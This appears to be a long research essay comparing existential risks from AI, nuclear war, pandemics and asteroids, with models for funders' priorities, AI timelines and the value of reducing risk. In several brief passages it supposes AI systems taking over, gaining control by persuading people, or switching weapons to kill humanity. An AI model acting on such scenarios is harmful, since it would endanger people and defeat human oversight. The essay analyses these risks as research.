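If x is 10%, AI is the greater danger, at 0.56% compared with 0.47% for nuclear war. If x is 20%, nuclear war is the greater danger, at 0.86% compared with 0.73% for AI. The order changes when x is about 14%. This calculation treats medians as if they combined exactly and uses the same x for both risks. A person who accepts all the superforecasters' numbers can therefore still put nuclear war first if they don't count future generations.

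AI differs from the other threats on this view because it might also save lives. Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI development to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, since that saves 800 million people in expectation. He would reject a ten-year delay to lower it by one point, since that would save 80 million in expectation, while nearly a billion people whom advanced AI might have helped would die of disease and old age. In his 2024 essay, Barnett suggests that delay is probably bad for people alive today unless the risk of extinction is above one in three, drawing on a model by Charles Jones. In that model, people who get steadily more satisfaction from growing wealth might accept a one-in-three risk. People with the stronger risk aversion that economists often assume would accept far less, unless AI also lengthened their lives.

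The billion deaths count against delaying AI only if AI would have prevented them quickly. One reader replied to Barnett that getting a new drug approved takes at least about seven years, even if an AI system invents it instantly. The argument also applies only to delay. Barnett considers alignment research clearly valuable for people alive today, so a funder comparing it with pandemic prevention can ignore the harms of delay.

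### Changing how good the future is

Nuclear war, pandemics and AI takeovers all threaten to remove most of the future's value. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that improving the future that survives can do as much good as preventing a catastrophe, and that maxipok is mistaken because it leaves this option out.

In their notation P is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, the reverse of its meaning in earlier formulas, and K is the expected value of the future given that none does. The subscript x marks an action and b a baseline in which the time or money goes to waste. If a catastrophe leaves a value of zero, the gain from the action is

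ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term, which MacAskill and Assadi call existential impact, is the value the action adds by making survival more likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the value it adds by making the future better if we survive. A lasting improvement of this kind is a trajectory change.

They illustrate the difference with terrorists who might soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, and so make the future 5% worse at every later time. Set K_b at 100. Without the government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With it, the value is 95. The formula gives

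(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Maxipok recommends the world government because it makes survival more likely. But the world government is the worse choice, and would be for any loss of more than 1%.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if our actions could lead only to futures that are nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. One of the three reasons they consider for believing it is that any decent enough civilisation may in time discover what is good and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it.

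Or perhaps the best future is easy to reach because there is a limit to how good things can get. A hundred billion happy people in a peaceful world may already seem close to that limit. But there does not seem to be a matching limit to how bad things can get, since one can always add more suffering. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy Earth were near the upper limit, while a universe devoted to suffering could be 10²² times as bad as the happy Earth is good, even a one-in-10²² chance of that universe could make human survival undesirable on balance, which a defender of maxipok would be unlikely to welcome.

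A third possibility is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to do with it. The future would then be either magnificent or comparatively worthless, depending on whether people chose that use. The evidence is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that the best things may be far better than the merely good. But sensations such as brightness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which points the other way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the hypothesis. Even if it is true, different groups might divide up space, and only some of them would choose the best use. The value of the whole would then depend on those groups' share of space and could lie anywhere between the two extremes.

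A separate defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, as when empires fall and constitutions lapse. MacAskill and Assadi think that AI could change this, because an AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check later versions against the original. They think some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They add that, if all other effects did fade, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would give no special priority to AI alignment, since an AI successor would count as survival. Barnett reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument.

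One of several objections readers raised is that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so finding cases where it goes wrong does not refute it. The test is whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule, and MacAskill and Assadi do not show that anyone can reliably find better actions. They precisely define the claim they attack, which is that in the highest-stakes decisions nearly every action close to the best overall is also close to the best at preventing catastrophe. But few defenders of maxipok may have believed anything that strong.

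A weaker version of Dichotomy might also be enough. Perhaps most arrangements that could become permanent and would move us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. Those arrangements would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another reader noticed that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, their successes and failures would average out, so the total would be hard to influence and reaching the stars at all would matter most.

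The most practical objection to pursuing trajectory changes is that countries are less likely to cooperate on them. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid an existential catastrophe, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern the world for ever, and a campaign to settle that question could start the conflict that everyone wants to avoid. This is a reason to think trajectory changes are less likely to be achieved, though it does not show that they are worth less.

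MacAskill and Assadi argue that people should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Their examples include the rights of digital minds, the governance of space and the institutions in place when AI overtakes humans. They still regard reducing existential risk as important. But for a funder choosing among existential risks, the formula implies that a programme's side effects on the surviving future can outweigh its reduction in risk. Programme B lowers the probability of catastrophe by three in ten billion. If it also made the surviving future worse by one part in a billion, it would do more than three times as much harm as good. Nobody can detect an effect that small, but some side effects are easier to foresee. Biosecurity based on mass surveillance might have the same Δp as biosecurity based on better vaccines,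 but it would be much more useful to a tyrant.

### How far V would have to differ

If one programme has k times the Δp of another, it remains the better choice unless the catastrophe it prevents would destroy less than 1/k as much as the other's would. The leads that follow from Greaves and MacAskill's inputs can therefore be turned into tests of L:

| Leading programme | Lead in Δp | Lead disappears if its L falls below this share of the other's |
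|---|---|---|
| AI over pandemics | 5,500 | 0.02% |
| AI over pandemics, if targeted biosecurity cost the same as AI safety | 22 | 4.5% |
| The same, with the 2008 survey's probabilities | 2.5 | 40% |
| Pandemics over asteroids | 650 | 0.15% |

If a pandemic would destroy the whole future, an AI successor would have to achieve more than 99.98% of what humanity would have achieved to overturn the largest of these leads, and more than 60% to overturn the lead of 2.5. The figure is 0.1% in Shah's toy model and 1% in Greenblatt's example, so neither would change the order in any row. If the loss is nothing, as Barnett thinks it may be, no lead is large enough to preserve the order.

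Barnett's point about delay can lower L for an AI takeover more than his point about successors. Suppose that human control has only a 1% chance of lasting, and that an AI civilisation would create 90% as much value as a human one. L for an AI takeover is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A pandemic that killed everyone before AI systems could support themselves would prevent both the human future and the AI one, so its L would be about 0.9, or 900 times as large. That is enough to reverse a 22-fold lead for AI, but if the lead were 5,500-fold, AI would still be ahead by a factor of six.

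Pandemics keep their lead over asteroids unless intelligence is at least several hundred times more likely to fail to return after an impact than after a plague. Grilo's formula puts the probability of that failure at 0.05% after an impact and 10⁻⁷² after a plague that spares the chimpanzees, a ratio far above this threshold. But adding a 10% chance that intelligence takes ten billion years to evolve raises both probabilities to about 9%, which leaves pandemics' 650-fold lead almost unchanged.

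## How one risk raises, lowers or comes before another

A nuclear war could make an engineered pandemic more likely, and an AI system that set out to kill people might use a pathogen to do it. A safe and capable AI system might help prevent wars and pandemics. Defining Δp as the change in existential risk from all sources allows for these connections in principle, but most estimates consider one catastrophe at a time and omit them.

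### Nuclear war as a risk factor

Ord calls something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the usual example of a war between great powers. Humanity might well recover from the war, but the fighting could push countries to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund research on worse ones.

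Let f be the probability of such a war. Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe if the war happens, and b the probability if it doesn't. Total risk is f × a + (1 − f) × b, so lowering the probability of war by Δf lowers total risk by

Δf × (a − b).

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Suppose such a war would add two percentage points to the risk of a later existential catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent tyranny. That adds 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08% to the danger from nuclear war, which roughly doubles it. If the war added ten points, the extra danger would be 0.4%, about the same as the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI. Whether AI or nuclear war is the larger risk could therefore depend on how much a nuclear war would raise later risks, which hardly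 anyone has tried to estimate.

Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, put the direct existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. Some readers have objected that 80,000 Hours often sets indirect risk at ten times the direct risk, which they find arbitrary. The ratio does look arbitrary, but leaving indirect risk out amounts to setting it at zero, which is harder to defend. Anyone who accepts Vasco Grilo's estimate of six in a trillion a year for extinction from nuclear war should think practically all of the existential danger is indirect.

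Critics of such low estimates argue that a war that destroyed Russia and the NATO countries could be dangerous indirectly. It could end international cooperation, and it could release the contents of secret biological weapons programmes while destroying the defences against them. It could also leave one government dominating the world just as powerful AI arrived, allowing a single ruler to impose their values permanently. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows how likely a permanent dictatorship is, or how much it matters which country develops powerful AI first. The same war would probably also destroy chip factories, which would slow AI development and give safety researchers more time.

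Even if the indirect danger is large, it justifies only some of the work on nuclear war. Growing food without sunlight could save billions of people in a nuclear winter but would do little to affect which government dominated afterwards. The programmes that best prevent immediate deaths are unlikely to also be the best at preventing permanent totalitarianism. Someone worried mainly about totalitarianism might do better to work on it directly.

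These chains of events also make risks harder to count. If a nuclear war led to the release of a pathogen that killed everyone, the extinction would belong to both nuclear and biological risk. Someone adding up total risk should count it once, but someone choosing what to work on should count it under both, because preventing either the war or the release would have prevented it.

### Whether to work on AI or on the means of harm

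AI may be a risk factor too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that it could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers, and that AI systems skilled in hacking and virology could make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. They propose deterrence, in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threat might work, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed country could itself start a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can raise other risks without reaching human-level intelligence. If governments merely believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less and take fewer precautions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could also help reduce other risks, and they don't try to work out whether it would raise or lower risk overall.

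"AI risk" and "pandemic risk" overlap, because most routes from AI to extinction pass through something more concrete, such as a pathogen, a war or a failure of the food supply. The broader category also tends to be given the higher probability. The risk from computers must be at least as large as the risk from AI, because AI systems run on computers, but that doesn't justify founding an institute for computer risk. Funders need to compare particular programmes rather than broad categories of risk.

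In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that the danger from people using software that excels at biology comes before the danger from superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at nearly everything) and deserves most of the money. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, and favours programmes that target these means of harm. Stalin had about a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services, and the same brain could not have done so in Switzerland. A superintelligence cut off from the world would likewise be harmless. Its peripheral systems would include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and words, which people already control and can already misuse, increasingly with the help of "savants",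 Sotos's term for programs that surpass humans in one or a few fields. Because a superintelligence has to excel at biology, software that excels at biology must exist before superintelligence does.

He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until somebody does it is

ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × P) years.

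With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, that is 231 years. If a superintelligence is as dangerous as one biologist, its arrival shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, it shortens a median of 23 years by less than seven hours. (Sotos counts a profound loss of technology as the end of civilisation, so these figures cover more than extinction.)

This result depends on treating a superintelligence as no more dangerous than one extra biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation every year, which makes it as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, so in this case the superintelligence matters. Sotos answers that far more than 3,000 people may already be able to build a pathogen that could end civilisation. About 180,000 people wrote five or more papers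 on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and if all of them count, the median is 3.8 years even without a superintelligence. But writing five papers is poor evidence that someone could build such a pathogen, and with a median of 3.8 years, civilisation would have had only about a 40% chance of lasting from 2021 until now.

Sotos also notes that if biologists have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to that risk. This follows from the product rule for surviving several risks. By the same rule, if a superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, stopping the biologists would barely improve the chance of survival.

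A better argument for working on the means of harm is that one defence can work against several attackers. Here is a made-up division of an 8% existential risk, in percentage points:

| Who causes the catastrophe | With a pathogen | With nuclear weapons | By other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with or without AI tools | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An AI system acting on its own | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A perfect method of keeping AI systems from acting against human wishes would remove the bottom row, or five points. A perfect defence against pathogens would remove the first column, or three points, if an AI system that could not use a pathogen did not switch to another weapon, but only two points if it did. A terrorist who knows only biology cannot easily switch, but a superintelligence probably could. It might also gain control without a weapon, by persuading people to hand over more and more decisions.

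Sotos thinks it is a dangerous mistake to treat all such defences as hopeless. Even a brilliant plan may require physical things that take time to make, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and people could use that time to respond. This is a fair reason to expect good biosecurity to give some protection against AI, though how much depends on how quickly the AI could find another way to attack. The bottom row of the table therefore mostly supports work on AI itself, and the top row mostly supports work on pathogens and weapons.

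### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

Sotos's advice to deal with the earliest danger first assumes that the dangers will arrive some time apart. How much the order matters also depends on whether a danger passes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* attributes the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it accumulates over time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. At 0.1% a year, a state risk adds up to about 9.5% over a century. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example.

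Each year of exposure adds to a state risk, which is some reason to reduce any such risk as soon as possible. With a step risk, it may be better to hurry, wait or proceed slowly, depending on the case. EA Forum notes that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made ones tend to be step risks, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made. But the correlation is loose. People made nuclear weapons, yet the danger from them has continued since 1945, and knowledge of how to design a pathogen would also last. The inference still holds on Ord's figures if AI is a step risk, because AI accounts for about 60% of his total. But AI could also become a state risk if every new model or developer brought another chance of disaster.

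Bostrom's distinction matters for priorities because a successful step might end exposure to other risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and warn of the consequences of large decisions. He expects existential risk to rise without one as other powerful technologies appear. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but the disease might kill the patient during a long wait.

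Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing, so the risk x must satisfy (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. Almost all of this benefit comes from medicine, so the 97% figure should not be applied to existential risk in general. Someone who cares about the whole future would accept much less risk, because future generations lose little if a cure for ageing arrives a few decades late.

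*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he considered the state risks of waiting small compared with the step risk from AI. The notes also present an objection based on the absence of visible aliens. There are about 10²² stars within view, yet no civilisation appears to have spread among them, so something must usually prevent this. An AI system that destroyed its makers and then settled other stars would be as visible as they would have been. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, it is therefore more likely to be something else, perhaps something that strikes before advanced AI. One commenter replied that the known risks are not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the obstacle is already behind us. That reply seems stronger than the objection, though neither helps much in choosing between pathogens and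 nuclear weapons.

### When to stop waiting

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) works out how long humanity should delay a system that could protect it from everything else. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and q the probability that launching the system now would end in catastrophe. Suppose that safety research reduces q by a proportion g each year. Another year's delay loses about h × (1 − q), the chance that another disaster strikes before a launch that would have succeeded. It gains about g × q. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

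q = h ÷ (g + h).

If safety research cuts the risk from launching AI by a tenth each year, and the risk from other causes totals 0.1% a year, humanity should launch AI when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 10%, this takes 23 years. The overall chance of survival is then about 97%, compared with 90% for launching at once.

Work on other risks therefore also reduces the pressure to launch a risky AI system. If better biosecurity and diplomacy halved h, humanity could wait about 30 years and launch at a q of 0.5%. In the model, if the background risk stays constant, humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because something else is otherwise bound to destroy humanity.

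A government that feared its own destruction might launch much earlier. If it put that risk at 1% a year, it would accept a q of 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%. Binder warns that sharing a safety technique could then increase existential risk, by making AI safe enough for such a government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole. The government would launch anyway once q fell to 9%, so sharing the technique would increase the risk only if somebody would otherwise have stopped the government or made AI safe sooner. Reducing the threat of nuclear war would help more reliably, because it would make the government more willing to wait.

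Binder's model assumes that a system either destroys humanity or protects it from everything. But weaker, more specialised AI tools might detect outbreaks or improve vaccines without anyone building a superintelligence. Waiting to launch would then not necessarily leave people equally exposed, because h could fall in the meantime.

### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

If advanced AI will arrive within a few years and then either destroy humanity or protect it, work on other risks may seem to have no time to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has recently made this premise much harder to dismiss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI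 researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large effect by November below 4%. They offer several possible explanations for the model's failure but reach no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

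The forecasts have also moved quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a system able to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. The forecasts could move again in either direction, but they are serious enough that a funder should plan for advanced AI before 2030.

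How much they should change priorities depends mostly on the chance that AI arrives late. Consider a programme that reduces the risk of a pandemic evenly over the next hundred years, and suppose it stops mattering once advanced AI arrives. If AI arrives in two years, 2% of the programme's benefit remains. Suppose a funder gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in two years, a 30% chance of arriving in ten, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. The expected share of the benefit that remains is

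0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

The programme loses about three-quarters of its value. If the funder moves all but 2% of the probability of a late arrival into the two-year case, the programme keeps about 6%. (These probabilities are invented; the forecasters gave no such breakdown.) Losing three-quarters of the programme's value would widen AI's narrowest lead over pandemics from 2.5 times to 10 times. That matters a great deal to a funder who thought the two were nearly equal, but it does not make biosecurity pointless.

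The calculation also assumes that the danger from pathogens is the same every year. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI will make pathogens easier to build and great-power war more likely, much of the danger may fall in the next few years, before any AI system can defend against it. If the risk of a pandemic were ten times as high in each of the next two years as in each of the following 98, those two years would contain 17% of the century's risk instead of 2%. People could also use the time after AI surpasses experts to prepare, but a friendly AI system would face the same physical delays that Sotos expects to slow a hostile one. It might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to produce billions of doses.

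Short timelines favour work that pays off soon. A reserve of protective masks could be ready within a year or two, but a ten-year programme to redesign vaccines would probably come too late if AI arrives in 2028. Short timelines can also reduce the Δp of AI safety work, because a student who starts a doctorate now may finish after the most important decisions have been made.

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. A pause would expose humanity for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so preventing them would become more valuable. A funder who expects AI to arrive soon unless people stop it, and who pays for efforts to stop it, should therefore keep some interest in the other risks.

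### What a single safe century is worth

All of this concerns a single transition. If the danger returns every century, even eliminating it for this century may gain surprisingly little. *High risk, low reward* derives this from a simple model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of human extinction.

Let E be the expected value of the future, counting from the start of this century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r, and then has the century's value v and a future that looks just as it did before. So

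E = (1 − r) × (v + E),

which gives E = v × (1 − r) ÷ r, or 4v if r is 20%. Now suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Humanity is then certain to get v + E, which is 5v. The gain is exactly one century's value.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth v, whatever the level of risk. At 0.1%, for example, the future is worth 999v, but removing the risk makes a difference only one time in a thousand. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is therefore worth f × v, and removing all the risk for N centuries is worth N × v.

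More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but leave it far below the millions of centuries in the usual arithmetic. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only half a century at present values when r is 20%. If a programme could instead reduce the risk in every future century by a tenth, it would be worth 0.56v. Reducing it by 90% in every century would be an extraordinary achievement, and would be worth 45v. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is very high should not assume that preventing it has astronomical value.

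### The time of perils

People who believe both usually assume that the danger will pass. Under the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for N centuries and then drops for good. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth the following number of centuries at present value:

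| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

If the perils never end, the same programme is worth only a tenth of the value of a century. It is worth far more only if the dangerous period is short and the period afterwards is extremely safe. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person in danger for a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving and should put a lot of effort into staying alive. The person in danger for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

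One of three reasons Thorstad examines for expecting the perils to end is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped. But even uniting all countries under one government would have a limited effect. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government does. It would have twenty times as many to protect as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population. Both factors are much smaller than the reduction in risk required by the hypothesis that the perils will end.

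Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but the model behind it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people worried about existential risk blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety, because each would rather let others pay.

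Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from an AI system able to take over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but humanity is many centuries from building them.

### Relying on AI to end the perils

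*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. This is the most plausible way for that period to be short, given how soon forecasters now expect advanced AI. But anyone who relies on it to justify work on pandemics or nuclear war has to accept that the value of that work depends on what AI does.

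Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, a 30% chance that it ends the perils, and a 60% chance that it does neither. If it ends them, the risk falls to 0.01% per century and humanity can expect about 10,000 centuries. If it does neither, the risk stays at 20% and humanity can expect five, including this one. Lowering the risk of a pandemic this century by Δp is then worth Δp times

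0.3 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 5 ≈ 3,000 centuries.

Almost all of this value comes from the 30% chance that AI ends the perils. If that chance fell to 3%, with the difference going to the case where AI does neither, the pandemic work would be worth about a tenth as much. So the case for very large stakes depends on AI ending the perils, but only in proportion to the probability that it will. A person who doubts that AI will go well should give pandemic work less weight without abandoning it. Even if AI were certain to do neither, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone would still save eight billion people and about five centuries of human life.

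AI work depends on the same hope, because preventing an AI catastrophe does not by itself make humanity safe from nuclear war or pathogens. If AI that avoids catastrophe has a one-in-three chance of ending the perils, as in the example, lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by Δp is worth about 3,300Δp centuries, only 11% more than the same reduction in pandemic risk. An increase of Δp in the chance that a harmless AI system also ends the perils would be worth about 10,000Δp centuries, or about three times as much as either reduction. This favours work on using AI for defence, provided that people can change that chance.

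Ending the perils would also require controlling more than the largest risk. If AI eliminated the danger from pathogens and from other AI systems but left a 1% risk of a fatal war in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about 100 centuries instead of 10,000. Lasting institutions to prevent war could then make the future a hundred times longer. But a single AI system or government powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also impose a permanent tyranny.

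## Whether to choose one cause or several

Someone who has ranked the existential risks by Δp still has to decide whether to put everything into the top one. A retired teacher who gives $1,000 a year, a foundation that gives $1 billion and a virologist looking for a job could agree on every estimate and still be right to do different things. (Whole societies are a separate case, because their spending makes everyone poorer.)

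### Small donors and large funders

Suppose a donor has d dollars, and that a dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp₁ if spent on risk 1 and by Δp₂ if spent on risk 2. If x dollars go to risk 1, the total reduction is

x × Δp₁ + (d − x) × Δp₂.

When the gift is too small to change either Δp, this is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end. The donor should give everything to risk 1 if Δp₁ is larger, and to risk 2 if Δp₂ is larger. Snowden (2019) reaches the same conclusion for simple cases in *Should we give to more than one charity?*

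Returns diminish very little over a small donor's gift. If a field already receives $200 million and progress grows with the logarithm of spending, a gift of $1,000 reduces the value of the next dollar by one part in 200,000. Splitting the gift would make sense only if the values of a dollar spent on each risk differed by no more than that, and nobody can estimate Δp so finely. But an adviser with many followers should plan as a large funder would, because 100,000 donors who each give $1,000 on the same recommendation move $100 million together.

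Take a foundation with $250 million. The world already spends $300 million on risk 1 and $50 million on risk 2. Doubling the spending on risk 1 would lower the probability of catastrophe by three basis points (0.03 percentage points), and doubling it on risk 2 would lower it by one. If returns are logarithmic, adding x₁ and x₂ million dollars removes

3 × log₂((300 + x₁) ÷ 300) + log₂((50 + x₂) ÷ 50)

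basis points. The effect of the next dollar is proportional to 3 ÷ (300 + x₁) for risk 1 and 1 ÷ (50 + x₂) for risk 2. At the start these are 0.01 and 0.02, so the foundation should begin with risk 2. Once it has spent $50 million there, the two are equal, and they stay equal if it then gives three dollars to risk 1 for every dollar it gives to risk 2. The remaining $200 million therefore divides into $150 million and $50 million.

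| Division of the $250 million | Basis points removed |
|---|---|
| All on risk 1 | 2.62 |
| All on risk 2 | 2.58 |
| Half on each | 3.31 |
| $150 million on risk 1, $100 million on risk 2 | 3.34 |

Putting all the money into either risk gives up more than a fifth of the possible reduction, while an even split gives up less than a hundredth. The common tendency to spread money too evenly would therefore do little harm here. A small donor who acts before the foundation should give everything to risk 2. After the foundation has spent its money, the donor can give to either risk.

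In practice, returns may fall faster than this. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much money in one focus area might do only twice as much good. The last nine-tenths of the money would then do only as much good as the first tenth, or a ninth as much per dollar. That money would do more good in a second cause, even one that started out only a fifth as good as the first.

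Each cause a funder takes on also has a minimum cost. Open Philanthropy (2015) says it used "substantial commitment" to mean a staff member spending much of their time on a cause for several years, with $5 million to $30 million a year in grants. A funder with $10 million a year can't make that commitment to six risks, and may achieve more by making it to one.

### When a worker's fit outweighs the ranking

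Money is equally useful to every field, but people are not. Let m₁ and m₂ be the amounts by which an average worker lowers the probability of catastrophe in two fields, and let f₁ and f₂ be what a particular person would achieve in each, as a multiple of the average. That person should work on risk 2 if f₂ × m₂ is greater than f₁ × m₁, which is the same as

f₂ ÷ f₁ > m₁ ÷ m₂.

An expert on biological weapons might be three times as good as the average worker in biosecurity but half as good as the average worker in AI safety, a ratio of six. If AI's lead over pandemics is the same for workers as for dollars, this ratio is enough to overcome the narrowest lead on Greaves and MacAskill's framework, which was 2.5, but not a lead of 22 or 5,500.

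The uncertainty about the lead doesn't mean she should go by her skills, even though she knows them much better. If she is certain of m₂ and thinks the lead is equally likely to be 2.5 or 22, the lead's expected value is about 12, and AI safety is still the better choice.

Retraining could change the answer. If she expects her work to matter for only four more years and would need two of them to learn the new field, her f₁ falls by half and her ratio doubles to 12, which makes the choice roughly a tie. If she had thirty years left, two years of retraining would barely change the ratio.

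The multiples should also account for who else would do the job. If the next candidate for an AI post would do 90% as well, taking it adds only a tenth of the post's work, plus whatever the other candidate does elsewhere. Taking a biosecurity post that would otherwise stay empty adds all of that post's work.

### Risk aversion when humanity either survives or doesn't

Investors spread their money because going bankrupt is far worse than having a poor year. Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification* points out that a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy, and so can take more risk. Many donors would still prefer to be fairly sure of achieving something.

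Suppose survival is all or nothing, with extinction worth 0 and survival worth V. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which allows for caution. One starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. With only two outcomes and a probability of survival S, the total is

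0 + r(S) × V.

A cautious person might use r(S) = S², and a risk-neutral person would use r(S) = S. Both functions rise with S, so both people prefer whatever gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

For example, suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. One plan has a 50% chance of removing four percentage points of that risk and a 50% chance of removing none. A more diversified plan removes 1.8 points for certain. The first plan is better despite being less predictable, because it gives humanity a 92% chance of survival, compared with 91.8% for the diversified plan. It is also better under the cautious person's rule, which values it at 0.846V and the diversified plan at 0.843V. Making the size of the reduction more predictable doesn't help anyone, because people will either survive or not.

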